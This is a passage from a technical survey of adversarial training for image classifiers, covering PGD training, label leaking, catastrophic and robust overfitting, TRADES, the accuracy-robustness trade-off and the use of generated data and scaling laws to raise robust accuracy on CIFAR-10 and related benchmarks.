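Defensive distillation showed at least two of these symptoms of gradient masking. When Carlini and Wagner ran the older attacks on distilled networks, they counted any success, however large the change to the image, and the attacks still found no adversarial examples. Adversarial images made for an undefended network also fooled the distilled one, although white-box attacks on its loss did not. Either observation would have exposed the problem in 2015 if anyone had been looking for it. Athalye and colleagues point out that these symptoms may not cover every case of masking. The defender also has the harder task of showing that no attack works, since a single successful one breaks the defence.

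The two defences in the study that did not obfuscate their gradients both train on adversarial images. One, which generates some of its training images on an earlier network, was left with 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015. The other, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its inventors' claims.

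## Adversarial training on attacked images

Researchers began training networks on adversarial images in 2013, four years before Mądry and colleagues published their version. The early networks resisted weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, often because training had distorted the gradients that the weak attacks relied on.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training searches for weights that make the average worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

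min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. A network with a worst-case loss close to zero on every image would have no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

Since the exact maximum is out of reach for a large network, the training loop uses an attack in its place:

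1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image using the network's current weights, for example with several steps of PGD from a random starting point inside the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Change the weights by a small step that lowers this loss.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack again from scratch, because the weights have changed.

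Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. With k attack steps and one weight update, each batch takes k + 1 of these pairs, compared with one in ordinary training. Training with seven-step PGD therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation. Adversarial training doesn't change the network's structure, so classifying an image afterwards takes no extra computation.

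### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, although new weights also change which image does the most damage. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s. If δ* is the only change that reaches the maximum loss, and the loss is smooth in the weights, then

∇θ [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient of the loss at the worst image. That image changes when the weights change, but near a maximum this change has a negligible effect on the loss.

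Neural networks don't fully meet these conditions. Their loss has kinks, which Mądry and colleagues considered too rare to matter. PGD also finds only a local maximum, so they applied the theorem to a smaller region of the budget in which that maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but may not lower it at a worse one elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum.

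Another problem is that when several changes tie for the maximum loss, the gradient at one of them does not always give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproving a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. Cevher (2023) gives a small counterexample in *Lecture 11*, with a single weight θ, a loss of θδ, and δ anywhere from −1 to 1. The worst-case loss is then |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, so the attack may return δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. The update then lowers θ below zero, which raises the worst-case loss however small the step.

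In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and wrongly concluded that moving the opposite way lowers it. That conclusion holds for a smooth function, but |θ| increases in both directions from its minimum.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method that combines several maximisers. Networks trained with it gained robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10, but standard PGD training did better on networks with the usual components, and they could not explain why. Cevher remarks that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter much in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily throughout training.

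Even an exact maximum might be the wrong target, because the attack maximises cross-entropy, while the defender wants to prevent wrong answers. In Cevher's four-class example, an attack that leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class with 0.51 causes an error with a loss of 0.71. An attack that leaves the correct class with 0.26 and each of the others with about 0.25 produces a higher loss, 1.35, but the answer is still right. An attack that maximises the amount by which a wrong logit exceeds the correct one avoids this problem. Training with such an attack made little difference in Cevher's comparison, where peak robustness under Auto-PGD was 44.32%, against 44.36% for ordinary PGD training.

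In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that adversarial training may not converge, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and trainer take turns making their best reply to each other. This can happen even though their game has a unique stable solution, which is robust.

### One-step training and label leaking

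In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their L-BFGS attack was too slow for much experimenting. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) made this training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, and computed new adversarial images as the weights changed.

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error rate under FGSM with a budget of 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network did misclassify an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training to 0.78% for a larger network trained with it. Much of the early interest in the method came from this improvement on clean images.

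Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet, using an Inception v3 network and 50 machines. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with attacked versions. They drew a new budget at random for every image, because networks trained at one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%.

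The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 1.5% against a multi-step attack, hardly better than an ordinary network's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step attacks, but saw no benefit and suspected that they needed much larger networks.

Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained with FGSM could be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and a single step produces a simple, predictable pattern. A network trained on these images can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. They therefore recommended computing the attack from the network's own predicted label, or targeting the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

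But avoiding label leaking did not make one-step training work. The ImageNet network whose accuracy fell to 1.5% had trained on the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the correct label.

### Borrowing attacks from other networks

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. When a one-step attack replaces the inner maximum, a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making its loss curve so sharply around each training image that a single gradient no longer points towards a harmful change. In the second case, the attack becomes weak but adversarial examples remain. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

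On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the one-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found. On the adversarially trained version from Kurakin and colleagues, it achieved only 7%. The two attacks also changed the image in less similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13. Adversarial training had made the gradients larger, whereas defensive distillation had shrunk them, but they pointed in the wrong direction for an effective one-step attack.

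This is gradient masking, and a usual symptom is that attacks computed on a different network work better than attacks computed on the trained network itself. One-step attacks computed on the trained network caused errors on 26.6% of images, while attacks computed on an undefended Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%. An attacker could also avoid the effect of the curvature by taking a small random step before computing the gradient.

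Ensemble adversarial training adds images attacked using other networks that are already trained. Those networks stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken the attacks by changing its own weights. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, in which the attackers had no access to its weights. The method gives much less protection against a white-box attacker. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

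### Training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues also attacked the current network, but with a stronger attack. They trained only on attacked images and started the attack from a new random point each time an image came up. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. They compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider.

| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
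|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows show label leaking most clearly. The networks are more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, but their accuracy is zero under PGD. Someone who tested them only with FGSM would have concluded that they were robust.

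The extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points and its robust accuracy by 2.1 points. Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification needs larger networks because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated to separate whole boxes of possible images instead of single points. On MNIST, their smallest networks learned to classify clean digits well, but when trained with PGD they gave the same answer for every image. This may be why Kurakin and colleagues had no success with multi-step training on ImageNet.

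A larger MNIST network, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, did much better. Training used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. The network reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer were in use, and each simply compared a single pixel with a threshold. Small changes to a dark pixel cannot get past such a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness on MNIST without adversarial training, and nothing so simple works for photographs. (Mądry and colleagues had tried building the learned tricks into a network by hand, and PGD fooled it on every test image, so the details evidently matter.)

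PGD training remains the standard baseline. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 85.04% on clean images and 44.28% under AutoAttack.

### Free and fast training

PGD training requires so much computation that researchers looked for ways to reuse or skip passes through the network. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used the fact that one backward pass can provide gradients for both the weights and the image. PGD training uses only the image gradient during the attack. Free training uses both gradients to update the weights and the change to the image at the same time, and repeats this m times on each batch. It then carries the change over to the next batch as a starting point. To keep the total computation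 at the level of ordinary training, it divides the number of epochs by m.

The number of repeats m also affects how much clean accuracy the network loses. On CIFAR-10, raising m from 2 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 91.45% to 85.96% and raised accuracy under PGD from 33.92% to 46.82%. The network trained with m = 8 was about as robust as the wide network from Mądry and colleagues. With m = 10, both accuracies were lower than with m = 8.

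Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported in *Fast is better than free* that free training still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet. They went back to FGSM, which needs only two pairs of passes per batch, and added a random starting point inside the budget. This is close to the small random step that Tramèr and colleagues had used to attack one-step training. With this change, one-step training could produce networks that resisted PGD, but the training was fragile and could fail suddenly.

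### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, a network's robustness to multi-step attacks collapses partway through training, while its robustness to the one-step training attack stays high or rises. In Cevher's comparison, a network at the end of FGSM training was 94.22% accurate under FGSM, 1.49% under ten-step PGD and 0.00% under Auto-PGD. The failure mostly affects one-step training, though *SORA* (2026) describes it as a problem of adversarial training more broadly.

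Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving a ResNet-18 every few batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training set), and most of the drop took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches around the drop, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

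The immediate cause of the collapse is the curvature that Tramèr and colleagues described. Pan found that the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse. After that, the one-step attack does almost nothing, and the network is in effect training on clean images. Testing with a weak multi-step attack does not reveal the problem. The network's accuracy appeared to rise to 86% under three-step PGD, while ten-step PGD was defeating it.

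It is less clear why training moves into this state and stays there. Pan attributes this to the training loss, which hardly changes along the way. Pan compared the network's weights with a running average of its recent weights, which kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss is almost flat in that direction, little pushes the weights back during training.

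This is a better explanation of why the network does not recover than of why it leaves. Pan treats the movement as random drift but concedes that the drift has a steady bias in plain FGSM training, where these measurements come from.

Two other accounts concern what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the change made by the one-step attack with a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that controls the network's answer. On this view, the network has overfitted to the pattern, which sounds much like label leaking. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that after the collapse the network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. This loss could equally be a result of the collapse, since whatever made the network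 robust is less useful once it is effectively training on clean images.

### Preventing the collapse

Most remedies either vary the attack or penalise curvature. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the gradient step and does not clip the result to the budget. GradAlign penalises differences between the gradients at nearby points, which targets the curvature directly but needs extra computation. Other methods start the attack from changes that worked earlier in training, or penalise large differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

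Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same networks with no extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 s |
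| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| LIET (removes label information from the attack) | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

Plain FGSM does not score zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, usually the one saved before any collapse. Stopping early is therefore a crude remedy for collapse, but it cuts off the rest of the training.

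Several one-step methods in the benchmark beat plain PGD training, but they also use weight averaging, which alone adds about six points to PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD with weight averaging and take well under half the training time. On TinyImageNet, LIET slightly outperforms PGD with weight averaging, at 19.88% against 19.77%.

These remedies are unreliable, however. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy across runs was 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start and 25.27 points for ELLE, a method designed to keep the loss close to linear. ELLE's large deviation suggests that at least one of its runs collapsed. NuAT, another such method, reached 50.10% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where PGD with averaged weights reached 26.90%.

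Pan's remedy reverses the collapse if it happens. After each epoch, the training program measures accuracy under PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the network's weights with their running average and continues training. On CIFAR-10, half the runs of the underlying one-step method collapsed without this reset, and none did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, with roughly half the compute of PGD training. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts as well. It depends on a training loss that already keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

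### TRADES

PGD training puts all its weight on attacked images, which leaves no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), adds a setting for this. They began by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two groups: images it already gets wrong, and images it gets right that lie close enough to a class boundary for an attacker to push them across. The loss has a term for each:

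L(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

p(x) is the network's output probabilities, and L is the cross-entropy on the clean image. Minimising L trains the network to classify clean images correctly. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. Minimising the KL term trains the network to give the same output on the clean and attacked images, whether or not that output is correct. The attack maximises this divergence, so it doesn't use the label.

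The weight β sets how much the divergence counts relative to the cross-entropy. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. A less confident network gives 0.6 both times, so its cross-entropy is 0.511 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.51. With β = 6, its total rises to 1.46, while the second network's stays at 0.51. A large β therefore favours stable predictions over confident ones, and on difficult images some of the stable predictions will be wrong.

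In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, increasing β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

It is less clear whether TRADES beats PGD training at the same clean accuracy. In Cevher's comparison, the best TRADES network had a clean accuracy of 81.64%, against 83.71% for PGD training. It was more accurate under ten-step PGD (47.85% against 46.74%) but less accurate under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack (43.34% against 44.36%).

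### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs. The clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data and a perfect training method.

Their argument uses a toy model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability, say, 95% and −y otherwise. It also has a large number d of weak features, each of which is random noise with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but with η = 3/√d, a classifier that averages all d of them is right about 99.9% of the time.

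An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then point to the wrong class on average, and the averaging classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. When d is large, the change is tiny and barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

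A more sophisticated classifier cannot avoid this problem. After the attack, a typical example of class +1 has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that look like class −1. The 5% of unaltered class −1 examples whose strong feature is misleading look the same. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must label most of these −1, so it gives the attacked examples of class +1 the same label. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. For 99% clean accuracy and p = 95%, the limit is 19%.

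The proof is sound, but it depends on classes that overlap once the attacker has made a small change. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether classes of real images overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes is about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can cover less than a sixth of that distance. When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns every picture to the class with the nearest image is both accurate and robust to changes up to r. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets and blamed current training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth enough or generalise poorly to new images. Adding dropout to robust training narrowed the generalisation gap.

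Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 training images. The nearest-image rule requires the class of every possible picture, and it classifies new photographs badly when it has only the training set. People easily recognise pictures altered by 8/255, which is good evidence that the toy model does not describe photographs at that budget. If Yang and colleagues are right, better training methods or more training images should narrow the gap between clean and robust accuracy, whereas in the toy model no amount of data would help.

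## What more data, larger models and more computing add to adversarial training

Between 2017 and 2024, the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 rose from 44% to almost 74%, while the basic method, PGD training, hardly changed. About half of the rise depended on additional training images, which researchers sought partly because they had found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly.

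### Robust overfitting

An ordinary image classifier usually gets better on new images, or at least no worse, the longer it trains. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is not true of adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which the learning rate (the size of each weight update) drops after 100 epochs. Shortly after that drop, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They called this robust overfitting and saw it on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

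| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting is a slower decline than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, and it happens even when the training attack is strong.

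Early stopping, which keeps the weights that did best on held-out images, recovers most of the lost robustness. With 1,000 images held out, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when the weights were chosen using the test set itself. Several newer methods look less impressive when plain PGD training is also stopped early. TRADES had reported 56.6% under 20-step PGD, using weights saved well before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues took the best weights from plain PGD training, with the same network and attack, they got 57.7%.

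They then tried standard methods for reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, blanking out a patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. None of them beat early stopping. Larger networks reached a higher peak accuracy but also overfitted. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which raised the best accuracy to 59.8%. These results suggested that the network was memorising how to resist attacks on its 50,000 training images, and that it needed more images.

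### Why robustness takes more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect a shortage of training data. They studied a simple model in which one training example is enough for good clean accuracy but far too few for robustness.

For example, suppose that each of 3,072 input values equals the class, +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.4. A linear classifier gets its weights by multiplying each training example by its class and averaging the results. With one training example, it classifies about 84% of new inputs correctly. If an attacker can change every value by 0.25, accuracy falls to about 31%. With ten training examples, accuracy is about 99.8% without the attack and about 92% under it.

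After training on one example, a classifier's weights consist mostly of that example's noise. This does little harm on an unaltered input, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input and their combined effect mostly cancels. The effects of an attacker's changes, however, add up across the noisy weights. Training on more examples averages out the noise in the weights.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) restate the general result for data that consist of random noise around two averages. If the noise is set so that a fixed number of examples always gives reasonable clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows with the square root of the number of input values. When there are enough input values, no learning method can avoid this gap. Photographs aren't distributed this way, so the theorem doesn't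 establish how many more of them a robust classifier needs.

### Images without labels

Carmon and colleagues also showed that the extra examples don't need to come with labels. Robustness requires the network's prediction to stay the same when an image changes slightly, and one can train for that without knowing the correct label. An ordinary classifier, though not robust, is accurate enough to supply approximate labels.

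"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to label 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. A new network was then trained on both sets with the TRADES loss. Its accuracy under the paper's strongest attack was 62.5%, against 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. A later test with AutoAttack measured the new network's accuracy at 59.53%.

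The extra images alone do not make a network robust. A network trained on the same 550,000 images without adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of zero. Whether the extra images have true or guessed labels matters little. On SVHN, which comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, using the true labels instead of guessed ones improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

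### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing it in many small steps. They trained the diffusion model only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labelled 100 million of its pictures with an ordinary classifier, and trained a robust network on a mixture of real and generated pictures. The network reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture with no extra images and 65.87% with extra real ones.

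Generated images can improve adversarial training even when the generator was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. Gowal and colleagues argue that standard augmentations such as cropping and flipping produce pictures too close to the originals, while a generator produces different ones from roughly the same distribution. To test how good the pictures have to be, they fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million pictures from it. Adding these extremely blurry pictures raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was still real.

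Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues compared several kinds of image generator in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Only the diffusion model, which produced better images, improved robustness much. Training on a million of its images alone produced a more robust network than training on the 50,000 real images alone, though 500,000 additional real images were still better.

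Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept nearly the same procedure and used a newer diffusion model. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the number of weight updates fixed, so that any gain had to come from the variety of the images and not from longer training. These are the AutoAttack accuracies of a medium-sized network:

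| Generated images | Best weights | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears with half a million generated images. This is the best evidence that it comes from a shortage of data, although Wang and colleagues describe its cause as still debated. Once overfitting is gone, longer training becomes worthwhile. Extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images raised the final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%, but longer training gained nothing without generated images. Image quality also affects accuracy, which was 57.78% with a million images made in five denoising steps and 63.35% with a million made in twenty.

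Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images and a larger network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% with 300 million, which was still the highest confirmed accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
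| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The later networks are also larger, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. The best RobustBench network trained only on the original 50,000 images is a better guide, and it reaches 58.09%. Larger networks and better training methods account for the first 14 points of the rise, and nobody has gone much further without extra images.

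Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, and the gap between them has shrunk from 43 points to 20. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that the conflict between the two comes from current training methods rather than from the images.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this could go. They trained eight sizes of wide residual network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the test loss:

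loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer images change B and E and give a higher loss. (The loss here is that of TRADES, so it covers clean and attacked images together.)

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of images. For a fixed number of operations, the formula gives the best split between a larger network and more images. If the images are good, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computing should go to roughly three times the weights and three times the images. If the images are very poor, most of the extra computing should go into the network.

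By this reckoning, the 267-million-weight network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used a similar amount to train a 79-million-weight network on more images, and reached 71.59%, about a point higher. The smaller network also takes less than a third as much computing to classify an image. Bartoldson and colleagues used more computing, over 10²¹ operations, to train their record network.

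The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Reaching estimated human performance, also about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

That is about four billion times the computing of the largest run used to fit the formula, and all the runs had the same type of network and training method. A different method would have its own constants, including its own E. The prediction that scale alone will bring only slow progress is therefore more reliable than the 90% figure.

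### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Part of the ceiling on robust accuracy may come from the test itself, which assumes that a change within the budget never alters what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption using the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified each attacked image. The three people also rated their confidence and later classified the unaltered versions.

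People did about a quarter worse on the attacked versions than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. Some showed nothing recognisable. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a fairly clear picture of something else.

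If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

Three people from the research team are a very small sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so small and blurred that they also misclassified some unaltered ones. The attacks were designed to fool the network, not people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. Still, the study weakens the common assumption that changes within the 8/255 budget never alter the class a person sees. Yang and colleagues had found that training images from different classes are much further apart than this, but they compared only existing photographs. An attack can create new images, some of which look like a different class to a person. A network with 100% robust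 accuracy at 8/255 would still have to give those images their original labels.

The problem may also be worse for better defences. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

### Transformers and harder datasets

Wide residual networks long ranked highest on CIFAR-10, while transformers led on ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer, whereas a residual network combines neighbouring pixels. Transformers tend to overfit small datasets, so they seemed a poor choice for CIFAR-10.

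Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, got round this by using the 50 million generated images from Wang and colleagues. Their smaller transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under PGD when trained on the original images alone, and 73.77% when nine tenths of its training images were generated. It also needed a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). With the optimiser usually used for residual networks, its clean accuracy was only 75.06%. Switching a residual network to the new optimiser made almost no difference, so the optimiser does not explain the transformer's advantage.

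Their larger transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. They present this as a gain of 3.9 points over the previous best, but that comparison leaves out the 73.71% reached by Bartoldson and colleagues, which reduces the margin to 1.26 points. Longer training contributed more than size. At 2,000 epochs the larger transformer was at 72.17%, less than a point above the smaller one, and the rest of its lead came from extending training to 10,000 epochs. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as in the setup they followed, that is 500 million images, as many as in the record run of Bartoldson and colleagues. The transformer was not on RobustBench in April 2026.

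Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each. The top RobustBench model, from Wang and colleagues, has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, where the standard budget is only 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 62.12%, achieved by a Swin-L transformer with an added component called MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 78.80%. Later attacks lowered the CIFAR-10 scores of networks with MeanSparse, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the ImageNet figures and notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024.

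### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy but seldom include what an ordinary network would have achieved. Bunzel collected all 186 adversarially trained networks from four RobustBench rankings and subtracted several reference accuracies from the clean accuracy of each. The references include the accuracy of the best ordinary network on a public leaderboard, the median one, the best one available in the year the robust network appeared, and one with the same architecture.

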